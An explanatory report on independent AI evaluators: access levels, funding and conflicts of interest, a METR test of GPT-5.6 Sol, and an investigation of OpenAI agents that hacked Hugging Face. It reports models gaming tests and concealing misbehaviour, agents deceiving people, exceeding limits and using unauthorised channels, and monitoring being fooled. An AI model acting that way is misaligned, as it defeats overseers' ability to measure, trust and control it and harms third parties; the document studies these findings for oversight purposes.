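# AI evaluation organisations and research-capable public institutions: what outside evaluators can do, why they follow the laboratories, and what it would take to lead research

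## What are AI evaluators, and what is a research-capable public institution?

AI evaluators are organisations that test advanced AI models and check what the developers of those models claim about safety. Most of their work concerns the few companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that develop the most capable general-purpose models. These companies are called frontier laboratories, or "laboratories" for short. Laboratories also test their own models, usually with more staff and computing power than any outsider has. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for outside evaluation partly because a company under pressure to release a model has a conflict of interest when it judges whether the model is safe. Its staff may also miss problems that people with other expertise would notice. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026)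 adds another reason. Some evidence about a model would help malicious actors or competitors if it were published, so Anthropic shows it to outsiders in confidence and lets them report their conclusions.

An evaluator normally examines a model that a laboratory has already built. A research-capable public institution is a publicly funded body that sets its own research agenda and has the staff, computing power and models to train, modify and study AI systems itself.

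The present field goes back to early 2023, when ARC Evals, a team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, tested early versions of two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. These were informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements. OpenAI didn't give the team the final version of GPT-4 or let it fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples). The team left the Alignment Research Center and became METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) on 4 December 2023. Governments founded the first public institutes late that year. The UK's AI Safety Institute dates its work from November 2023 and became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. It agreed to test models jointly with its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

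### Evaluations and audits

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are measures, such as refusals and filters, that a developer adds to prevent misuse. Brundage and colleagues also use "evaluation" for measuring companies, but the narrower sense is easier to distinguish from "audit".

Tests of hacking skill show how an evaluation works. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a post published before the institute changed its name, describes a format called capture the flag. Testers set up a target computer system and hide a "flag" somewhere in it. They wrap the model in a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, prompts it and helps it recover from errors. The model then tries to carry out the steps of a break-in by itself. Finding the flag counts as success,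 so a program can score the test. Testers also need a baseline, meaning the results of human experts, novices or other models, because a success rate means little alone. Even with a baseline, the result only describes how the model performs on those tasks. A claim about risk also requires an argument about how a real attacker would use the skill. The institute found that a model's performance can vary greatly from one area of hacking to another, so a weak result in one area does not show that the model is weak in others.

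In an audit, an outside party with access to non-public information checks a developer's claims and practices against a standard, such as a law, an industry norm or the developer's own safety policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, includes commitments on how the company writes and redacts its Risk Reports and how it selects external reviewers. In April 2026 Anthropic added that its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must receive regular briefings and has the power to approve the choice of reviewers. An auditor might check whether the company had kept these commitments without ever prompting a model, by asking for the dates and minutes of the briefings, finding the record of the trust's approval, interviewing the staff who wrote a Risk Report and comparing its full text with the published version.

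No published case is a full compliance check like that, but METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come nearest. For the first, in October 2025, Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts, and METR (2025) obtained further confidential evidence in writing and in conversation before judging the redactions justified on balance. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed one section of a later report, on the catastrophic risk from models that automate research and development. Both times, METR tested whether an argument held up, not whether the company had done everything its policy requires. Brundage and colleagues count the 2025 review among the first audits at AAL-1, the lowest of the four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) they propose for grading how much confidence an audit can give, though they also write that frontier auditing in their full sense does not yet exist.

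### What an outsider can see, and when

When a model fails a test, either it lacks the skill or the testers did not find a way to bring the skill out. Elicitation is the effort to bring out the most a model can do. UK AISI's methods include rewording prompts, adjusting the model's settings, fine-tuning it, getting round its safeguards and building a better scaffold. The institute wrote that it was a long way from being able to claim that it could get as much out of a model as a determined user might, and that the science was too young for evaluations to certify a system as safe. Testers can also overstate a model's ability if they tune their prompts on the same tasks that they later score, so the institute keeps the two sets of tasks separate. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), evaluators describe a newer worry that models increasingly recognise tests and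 change their behaviour to pass them.

How far elicitation can go depends on access. Black-box access lets an evaluator only send inputs to a model and read the outputs. White-box access also shows the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and its activations, which are the values it computes while processing a prompt. Grey-box access lies between the two and might include the probabilities behind each word or the model's written reasoning. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains that black-box results depend heavily on which elicitation techniques the evaluator uses, because nobody can try more than a tiny share of the possible inputs. Black-box methods have also proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour.

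Authors draw the boundaries between these levels in different places. *Expanding External Access* puts fine-tuning on an evaluator's own data under grey-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts training data as part of white-box access. Brundage and colleagues do the same in their glossary, but elsewhere in the paper they put training data and custom fine-tuning in a separate category, "outside-the-box". A claim of white-box access is therefore hard to interpret without a list of what the laboratory provided.

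Outsiders can examine a model at four stages:

- During training, developers save copies of the model as they go. Each copy is a checkpoint. With a series of them an evaluator can trace when a capability or an unwanted tendency appeared.
- During internal use, a laboratory's own staff put the model to work, often before the public can use it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers this stage. It was a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.
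- Before release, evaluators test a version close to the one that customers will get, generally within a few days or weeks.
- After release, they can study the model in ordinary use and test it again when the developer adds something that changes what it can do, such as web search.

The stage at which a model is tested matters because the laboratory has fewer options later on. If evaluators find a problem during training, the laboratory can change the training. After release, it can still repair safeguards, change the next version or withdraw the model, but people are already using the model and some of the harm may be done. Most outside testing has come late in this sequence. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says that embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access like an employee's, will be able to watch models take shape in training,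 and that today's external evaluators cannot.

Open-weight models are a partial exception to the need for permission. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone with enough hardware, such as a university group, can run, inspect and modify them without signing an agreement. But outsiders get these models only after release, often without the training data or earlier checkpoints, and what they learn may not apply to the closed models that most concern evaluators.

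### Four kinds of body

Non-profit evaluators include METR and SecureBio, which tests what models can do in biology. Commercial evaluators include the consulting company Accenture, which became one of the largest when its AI arm, Faculty, agreed in September 2026 to place evaluators inside Anthropic. Public institutes that mainly test models, such as UK AISI and CAISI, are government bodies and can draw on national-security expertise that private groups lack. Research-capable public institutions would also test models, but as part of their own research programmes.

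An organisation can run tests that it did not design. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four ways of developing evaluations: governments can do it themselves, share the work with contractors or pay third parties through grants, and AI companies can develop their own. A public institute that ran only tests written by contractors or laboratories would be useful but would have very little research capacity.

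### Five marks of research capacity

Public institutes range from those that mainly test AI models to those that can lead research, with no threshold between them. Five features help to place an institute on this range. "Compute" in the table means the processing power needed to train and run models.

| Mark | A body with little of it | A body with much of it |
|---|---|---|
| Its own agenda | Tests whatever model a laboratory is about to release | Pursues questions that no release has prompted |
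| Ability to train or modify models | Sends prompts to a finished model | Fine-tunes models, or trains new ones from the start |
| Its own compute | Relies on credits or free access from a laboratory | Controls enough hardware for its own experiments |
| Specialist staff | Has a few testers in one risk area | Has teams that can build models as well as test them |
| Funding that no laboratory can withdraw | Lives on fees from the companies it examines | Has public or philanthropic money committed for years |

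A body can score high on one mark and low on another. UK AISI chooses its own risk areas and writes many of its own tests, so it is already partly research-capable. A non-profit could also have most of the five marks. "Public" means that taxpayers fund the body and that it answers to a government.

Staff may be the scarcest resource. Brundage and colleagues estimate that, around the start of 2026, the specialised non-profits and government-backed institutes together employed only a few hundred people full-time to assess frontier AI. Those few hundred had to cover every release, though the field has grown since.

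The table's mark on funding is stricter than the terms many researchers have asked for. On 18 September 2026 more than 100 of them signed a letter on what would make embedded evaluators "meaningfully independent", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. They asked that frontier companies not own or control the evaluators, that the evaluators do no other significant business with those companies, and that no payment depend on the findings. A flat fee from a laboratory would meet the last condition but not the table's mark, because the laboratory could decline to renew the contract.

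The five marks describe what an institution could still do if the laboratories refused it access to their own models, using open-weight models or models it had trained itself. Access to the laboratories' models is not one of the marks because a laboratory can refuse it to even a well-equipped institution, unless a law or contract requires it.

### Shaping the research frontier

An organisation shapes the research frontier when it produces questions, methods or results that laboratories and other researchers then take up. Publishing a paper is not enough. According to Brundage and colleagues, UK AISI and CAISI have found problems before release that developers then fixed. Those fixes made particular products safer, but they would count as shaping the frontier only if the methods used to find the problems, or the explanations for them, changed what others worked on.

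Written safety policies, in which a laboratory says how it will keep the risks of its models acceptable, are a clearer case of uptake. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* credits METR with introducing the concept in 2023. Anthropic published the first policy in September of that year, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. It adds that the policies served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. The spread of the policies is well documented, but METR's part in starting it is less certain, because the account is METR's own and its public post explaining the idea came out a week after Anthropic's policy. The idea is also a proposal about how companies should govern themselves. It is harder to say whether outsiders can have the same effect on technical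 research, since experiments on frontier models require resources that a policy proposal does not, above all compute and the models themselves.

Evaluation and research do not include the power to stop a release. That power belongs to a regulator, if the law grants it to anyone. An evaluator who finds a dangerous capability can tell the developer and, where the contract permits, the public, but the developer decides whether to go ahead. A regulator could block a model based on someone else's tests, without doing any research itself. A government might want both functions and might put them in one agency, but it would have to grant the legal authority and build the research capacity separately.

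## Who evaluates frontier models, and who pays for it?

Laboratories run most of the evaluations they publish. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps every evaluation cited in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, and finds that 68% of the 519 evaluations were internal. The rest involved a small group of outside evaluators who recurred across developers, and some of them received money from developers they helped to evaluate. These counts cover only what evaluators and funders disclose. Brundage and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind, for example, often mentions outside testing without naming the testers.

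### The private evaluators

Most of the organisations in the table specialise in one kind of risk or one method. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Organisation | Speciality | Legal form | Staff | Main sources of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | AI agents and the risk of losing control of them | Non-profit | 25 technical and 7 operations, plus leadership and policy | Donations, a small EU contract |
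| Apollo Research | Deception by models | For-profit since January 2026 | About 15–20 at that time | Investors, some philanthropy |
| Transluce | White-box evaluation, tools for studying agents | Non-profit | – | Donations |
| Goodfire | Interpretability (how models work internally) | For-profit | – | – |
| Redwood Research | Keeping untrustworthy models under control | Non-profit | – | – |
| SecureBio | Biological risks | Non-profit | – | – |
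| Irregular | Hacking and security | For-profit | – | – |
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks and data on AI progress | Non-profit | – | Grants, mostly from one funder, and contracts |
| AVERI | Standards and pilots for audits | Non-profit | – | – |
| Vals AI | Benchmarks of professional work | For-profit | Tripled in six months of 2026 | Investors, customers |
| Accenture, through Faculty | Consulting, embedded evaluation | For-profit | About 400 at Faculty when Accenture agreed to buy it | For its evaluation work, Anthropic |

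Some of these organisations are evaluators only in a loose sense. Epoch AI mostly measures how fast AI is advancing, and its benchmarks are more for comparing models than for judging whether a model is safe. AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, exists to promote outside audits and develop standards for them, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Its founder, Miles Brundage, is the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. AVERI has also begun to try out methods. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an AVERI pilot in which Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts.

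Apollo Research was a non-profit project and is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Apollo Research (2026) explained that demand for its evaluations was growing quickly and would be hard to meet as a non-profit. Investors led by the venture firm 50Y paid for a product arm that builds tools for monitoring AI agents. Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission first. It will reserve a second such seat once the board grows to six. These seats offer some protection against investors' influence but less against customers' influence, because Apollo wants to sell its tools first to companies at the forefront of building or using agents, which could include laboratories whose models it evaluates.

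Other commercial evaluators have grown without ever being charities. Gray Swan, a security company that came out of research at Carnegie Mellon University, is named in 11 recent system cards. It has raised $40 million, according to RegTech Analyst's *Gray Swan raises $40m to make AI deployment secure*.

### How much money they have

METR's finances are the best documented. Its tax return, in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, shows that it received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024 and spent $8.2 million, about half of it on pay. METR's *Updates* reports commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

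A commitment can cover several years, though, so it is not the same as a year's income. In October 2024 a group of donors called The Audacious Project promised about $38 million to a joint programme of METR and the research organisation RAND, including about $17 million for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). That promise alone was larger than all the contributions on METR's return for the year. The $71 million may also have to last several years.

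Epoch AI's *Funders* lists its larger gifts individually. They total about $50.1 million since 2022, including a single grant of $22.7 million from October 2026. Krishnan (2026) announced in *Series A* that Vals AI had raised $40 million in August 2026 at a valuation of $400 million, and put its revenue at eight times that of the whole of 2025. Adding these figures together would be misleading, because METR's donors have made pledges, Epoch AI's list covers more than four years of grants, and Vals AI sold shares to investors who expect a return.

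All of these sums are small compared with a laboratory's resources. The Illinois audit law that starts to apply in 2028 covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to MINT. A company just above that threshold takes in about seven times METR's $71 million every year, and the leading laboratories take in far more. For evaluation alone, Anthropic expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for its arrangement with Accenture, and Accenture expects to invest the same amount. Spread evenly, Anthropic's share would be $200 million a year, about 24 times what METR spent in 2024.

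So a single laboratory can outspend the non-profits on outside evaluation. The comparison is a weaker guide to what each side can do. Anthropic's billion is only an expected figure, METR's spending has surely risen since 2024, and money alone does not give an evaluator good judgement. METR also has more resources than its budget shows, because laboratories let it use their models for free.

Money matters most for hiring. In an earlier appeal for donations in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder Barnes called growing the team the central constraint on METR's work, and wrote that fundraising limited recruitment because pay at AI companies was "skyrocketing". The highest salary on METR's 2024 return was $243,560. Evaluators do sometimes win the competition for staff. Transluce claims on a Manifund fundraising page, *Transluce fund scalable democratic oversight of AI*, that it regularly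 competes with top laboratories "and win[s]". METR's *Progress Report* (2026) credits donors with making it possible to hire from leading PhD programmes.

### Philanthropy

Donations free an evaluator from having to please the company it examines, but few donors fund this work. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, supplied about $47.8 million (96%) of the $50.1 million in funding that Epoch AI lists. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research general support* records a recommended grant of $2,178,700 to Apollo Research. FAR.AI, a research group that also tests safeguards, received commitments of over $30 million in 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the main supporters. The last two also fund METR and Epoch AI.

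If one of these funders lost interest, several evaluators would have to cut back at the same time. These funders may also agree on which risks matter, and then nobody pays to study the others. METR is less exposed than Epoch AI because it also lists donors outside this group, such as The Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation.

Donors can have ties to the laboratories too. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times. When Barnes wrote her appeal, METR was willing to take gifts from laboratory employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts stayed below half of its funding. METR now refuses any donation made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. This addresses the part of Sacks's complaint about staff money, but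 not investors or personal ties, which no rule about donations can remove in a field this small.

### Fees from the laboratory

When evaluators compete for contracts from the companies they evaluate, a strict one risks losing work to a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues note that the resulting bias can be unconscious, so even a sincere evaluator may be biased.

Accenture is the most important case because of the size of its contract and its other business with Anthropic, which will fund its evaluation work directly. In December 2025, nine months before that agreement, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint Accenture Anthropic Business Group, with a practice built around Claude and Claude training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Accenture therefore makes money by helping businesses adopt the models that Faculty will evaluate. If an evaluation produced a damaging finding about Claude, Accenture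 could lose customers as well as the evaluation contract. The joint business also seems to conflict with the researchers' letter of 18 September, which ruled out other significant business of this kind.

Accenture still has advantages as an evaluator. It is big enough to survive losing one client, whereas a small evaluator that depends on two or three contracts might not be. It also gained a large staff from Faculty, which had about 400 people when Accenture agreed to buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK’s Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026). Anthropic defends paying Accenture directly by saying that the work is urgent, and wants pooled or government money to take over in the long run. It is also in talks with METR, which would use its own funds to take part. A second evaluator that Anthropic does not pay would be a useful check on Accenture if both could examine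 the same things and publish separately.

Some non-profits also receive fees. Epoch AI lists paid or collaborative work with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, including developing the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath with OpenAI. It aims to charge at least what industry consultants would, so that donations do not subsidise its partners, and it considers editorial independence when choosing projects. Epoch AI also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, so that it would have more money in the scenarios where its work mattered most. These investments give an organisation that reports on AI progress a financial stake in that progress.

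Vals AI depends on investors who want it to grow. Some of its customers are businesses choosing between models, and they want accurate scores because they lose money if they choose badly. Laboratories, however, want benchmarks on which their new models show progress. Krishnan lists both needs as part of the company's market but does not break down its revenue, so it is hard to judge which matters more to the business.

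### Free models

METR has never accepted funding from AI companies, but it uses "significant free tokens". Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and developers normally charge for them by the million. METR uses its free tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations, and several laboratories have given it access to their models even when it was not evaluating anything for them.

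Even a laboratory that has never paid METR a fee could impose a cost on it by ending this arrangement. METR could probably afford to pay for its use of released models, now that its income has grown, but it cannot buy early access to unreleased ones. Brundage and colleagues write that evaluators may avoid findings or disclosures that would put future access at risk, because that access depends on good relations with the laboratory. This pressure applies to every evaluator that needs a laboratory's permission, whoever funds it.

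### Government contracts

A government can pay an evaluator without needing anything from the laboratories. METR receives money from the UK's AI Security Institute and has a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI. Epoch AI has advised the AI Office and a British ministry. Government demand for this work is likely to last because, according to the donor adviser Founders Pledge, CAISI, the AI Security Institute and the AI Office have to subcontract or rely on outside expertise to fulfil even their basic mandates.

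Public contracts make an evaluator dependent on politics. A new government can let a contract lapse or redirect it to the risks it cares about. A government that hopes to attract AI companies may not welcome a finding that embarrasses one of them. An evaluator that earns money from a public institute is also poorly placed to criticise that institute's own tests. These are minor worries for METR at present, because the European contract provides only a small part of its income.

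### What Enron and Wirecard teach

The standard warning about auditors comes from finance. Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after years of hiding its debts, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had been earning large consulting fees from it on top of the audit fee. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* draws the lesson that "financial dependence undermines oversight", and proposes that laboratories pay into a common fund. Wirecard, a German payments company, failed in 2020 when €1.9 billion of its reported cash turned out not to exist. Its auditor, EY, had approved the accounts for years and had reportedly relied on documents from the company and a trustee instead of asking the bank.

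Enron is mainly a warning about incentives, and its closest parallel is Accenture, which also sells other services alongside its client. The pressure on an AI evaluator could be even greater, because laboratories mostly take part in outside evaluation voluntarily and can dismiss an evaluator without replacing it, while a listed company that dismisses a strict accountant has to appoint another.

Changing who pays the auditor is the usual remedy for conflicts of interest like the one at Enron, but it would help less in AI. Auditors have a legal right to see a company's books, so they are fairly independent once their fee is secure. An AI evaluator with a guaranteed income would still need the laboratory's permission to test its next model.

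An auditor can also fail by trusting evidence from the client, as Wirecard's did, and evaluators who take no fee run the same risk. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it gave the company an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading. Nothing suggests that the answers were wrong, and asking for them was better than not asking. But METR could not have confirmed all of them from outside, whoever funded it.

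The analogy is weakest on standards. Accountants work to detailed rules and can verify facts such as how much cash is in the bank. Brundage and colleagues observe that AI evaluators use different scoring methods and often don't state the criteria for a pass. An evaluator who stopped elicitation a week early would have made a debatable judgement rather than an identifiable error, and it would be very hard to prove that a fee had influenced it.

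Nobody has yet shown that paid AI evaluators reach more favourable conclusions than unpaid ones. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces the funding but doesn't measure its effect on results. Brundage and colleagues find little evidence on how well other payment models would work, and they recommend none of them. The accounting scandals are a good reason to disclose and restrict financial ties, but they don't show how biased AI evaluation is. Once a model is public, a rival can also repeat many of the tests, which is a safeguard Enron's shareholders lacked. The rival still can't check what happened in training or inside the company.

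### Alarming results as publicity

Anton Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that an AI developer can gain from findings that sound harsh, as well as from the kind of leniency auditors showed their clients in financial scandals. If an evaluator reports that a model can scheme, plan or help with hacking, the public learns that the model is both dangerous and impressive. Looking impressive benefits a company that claims to be close to human-level AI. The company can encourage such findings through the access it grants and the results it features in its system cards.

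Evaluators have their own incentive to emphasise dramatic results, which attract journalists and funders. Careful estimates of how often a model misbehaves attract far fewer, since a 1% rate makes almost as good a headline as a 50% rate. Leicht worries that the public will get used to alarming reports followed by ordinary releases, and that politicians will come to see evaluation as part of the laboratories' marketing, though he does not accuse evaluators of bad faith.

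Leicht also points out that the same funders often support both evaluators and the policy groups that lobby for mandatory evaluation. He predicted that opponents would use this against them, and Sacks's attack on METR is close to what he expected. *Frontier AI Auditing* is open to a similar objection, because it calls for more money and demand for auditors and its authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Epoch AI. This is a reason to check its argument carefully, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

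METR's own record is the best reply to the publicity argument. In 2025 it published a trial in which AI tools made experienced software developers 19% slower, a result that no laboratory would have chosen for its marketing. Its 2026 assessment of agents inside four companies was mixed. METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation. A METR researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic disabled or fooled its existing monitoring systems with modest effort, a finding that makes Anthropic's safeguards look weak and does not make Claude look more capable.

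Another of Leicht's complaints is that sceptics can dismiss a result because the testers prompted the model to misbehave. The assessment avoids this problem because METR gave little weight to staged demonstrations and drew on incidents from real use, its own tests and private reports from the companies. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, but it knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken extreme actions to gain long-term power.

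This record contradicts the criticism that evaluators publish only frightening results, but it doesn't resolve the criticism of laboratories, which still write the system cards and decide what goes in them. METR is also an unusually favourable example because it receives large donations and takes no fees. An evaluator whose business depended on being named in system cards would have more reason to produce results that laboratories wanted to publish.

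As a remedy, Leicht proposes separating the people who carry out evaluations from those who campaign for them. Evaluators would become ordinary companies with less attachment to a cause, and governments and civil society groups with no stake in the industry would hire them and decide what they test. Apollo Research's conversion and the growth of Vals AI show that part of this is happening. But there are still few independent customers, and in the largest contract so far, Anthropic chose the evaluator and is paying for the work.

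## How does an outside evaluation run, and what does the laboratory control?

The laboratory chooses the evaluator, the version of the model, the kind of access and the date, and it usually reads the results before the public does. The evaluator designs most of the tests, runs them and scores them.

### From the contract to the published report

An evaluation of an unreleased model can start only once the laboratory agrees to it. METR lists 15 model evaluations and marks 12 of them as partnerships with the developer. The other three covered open-weight DeepSeek and Qwen models, which can be evaluated without the developer's agreement.

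The laboratory and the evaluator normally sign a non-disclosure agreement, which affects how the evaluator works internally. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), each unreleased model gets an animal codename such as "playful-panda", which staff use even with colleagues who know which model it is. Only the researchers on an evaluation can prompt the model or see its answers, which protects the laboratory's secrets but leaves fewer colleagues to check the work. Staff must base any comment about a laboratory on public information, so some of the people who know most about unreleased models can't correct public mistakes about them. Outside official communications, METR also asks staff to avoid statements such as "No lab currently has anything close to being able to do this task".

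The laboratory decides whether to provide an early checkpoint or the final model, and whether to include safeguards. These choices affect what the results mean, because a test of a model that refuses dangerous requests measures its safeguards as well as its skill. The laboratory also decides what access evaluators get. This is usually an API, which lets their software send prompts to a model running on the laboratory's computers. Some laboratories also share the model's written reasoning or internal documents.

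Who designs the tests depends on the purpose of the evaluation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, describes three purposes. Outsiders can confirm the laboratory's work by repeating its tests or reviewing its methods and reasoning. They can check the same safety claims with methods of their own. They can also supply expertise the laboratory lacks, for example in biological weapons.

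Evaluators have the most freedom when they use their own methods and the least when they review the laboratory's. In 2025, for instance, OpenAI fine-tuned its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it, and METR (2025) reviewed the experiments. OpenAI's guidelines set out which kinds of recommendation were in scope. The scope was deliberately narrow, and METR made 17 recommendations within it.

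The evaluator mostly controls elicitation and the test runs, choosing the scaffold and prompts and deciding how often to repeat each task. The laboratory still limits this work by setting how many tokens the evaluator can use, how fast it can use them and how much time it has.

The evaluator then scores the runs and checks them for cheating. A scoring program can't always distinguish a real solution from a trick, so someone has to examine the transcripts, which record what the model wrote and did. The model's reasoning often makes a trick easier to recognise, but the evaluator sees that reasoning only if the laboratory shares it.

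Finally, the evaluator writes a draft, the laboratory reviews it, and the evaluator publishes the agreed version. Some evaluators publish a record of this process. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it released two versions of its review and an appendix on how they differed.

### A routine case: GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before OpenAI released it publicly (METR, 2026). METR had API access to the final checkpoint and to a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. It could also read the model's raw chain of thought, which is its unedited written reasoning. OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up Codex, its coding scaffold, and updated its answers to a questionnaire METR had used for the *Frontier Risk Report* earlier in the year.

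METR gave the model over 100 software tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The aim was to find the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time. A task's length is the time a person would need to do it. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the horizon does not measure how long the model can keep running. To calculate the horizon, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. The model usually succeeds less often as tasks get longer, and the horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to 50%.

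GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested on the same scaffold. By cheating, METR means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In another it used its intermediate submissions to learn about tests that it was not supposed to see. The time horizon depended on what METR did with such runs:

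| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

Suppose a task takes a person ten hours and the model cheated on every attempt. Counting these runs as failures lowers the success curve at ten hours and shortens the horizon, while counting them as successes keeps the curve high. If METR counts cheating as success on enough of the long tasks, the curve doesn't fall to 50% within the range of the tests, and METR has to extend it beyond the longest task. The 270-hour figure is such an extrapolation, far outside the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

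If METR discards the runs instead, the ten-hour task disappears from the data. METR lost several of its most informative long tasks this way, which is why the second interval is so wide. Its upper end is 11,400 hours, more than a year of work around the clock.

None of these treatments is clearly right. Counting a cheating run as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with a solution it never produced. METR also believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how much a model cheats. Transformer reports that the standard method put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest figure would have put it far ahead. METR published all three numbers, which let readers see how much the result depended on the treatment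 of cheating.

METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement, but it still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol's software and research skills were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. It did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research and development, or that it reached the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. METR based these conclusions on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. Its judgement on the most important question therefore depended partly on the developer's own results, even though METR had run a large test itself.

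METR concentrated on capabilities and said less about alignment, meaning whether a model's aims match its developers' intentions. It knew from its own observations and from incidents OpenAI shared that the model cheated and sometimes concealed misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that these faults were fairly obvious and that OpenAI had detected and reported them, because this suggested OpenAI would also notice something worse, such as systematic attempts to gain power. It also credited OpenAI for monitoring its internal use of the model and for not training the model to make its reasoning look better.

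This reassurance is limited, because a company that catches clumsy misbehaviour could still miss misbehaviour that a model hides well. METR wrote that it might become more worried if a future model showed far fewer faults, as the model might have learned to avoid detection. It added that an ordinary test before release can't settle whether this has happened, because an evaluator would need deep access to the laboratory's internal systems.

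Such a test can miss a lot. OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, a month before METR published its evaluation. METR's summary doesn't mention the message boards, and OpenAI may not have known about them at the time.

OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post. Both sides understood informally that this review was to check for confidential information, and it did not lead METR to change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. For this reason, METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, though it also called the exercise "an excellent step forward".

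### An incident case: the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR investigated the agents' behaviour with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. Their 91-page report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), appeared on 26 August, the same day as a 37-page report by OpenAI (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). The three investigators write that they spent six days on OpenAI's premises, over three visits. As is usual for METR, they took no fee but used free credits, in this case worth about $400,000.

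On 29 July they and OpenAI agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part in the attack?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate?
7. Did the benchmark they were working on, ExploitGym, contribute to the misbehaviour?

The first six questions resembled ones in a proposal that METR had published the day before, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The agreement left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. It also left out how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR's proposal had treated this as a central question, along with the agents' motives.

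OpenAI also set the period, from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all of the data came from the last week of that period. The agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but the agreement did not cover this. In a letter to OpenAI, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited reporting by The New York Times that the company had dictated the terms and allowed data from only one week. The complaint is fair about the data, though the formal period was longer.

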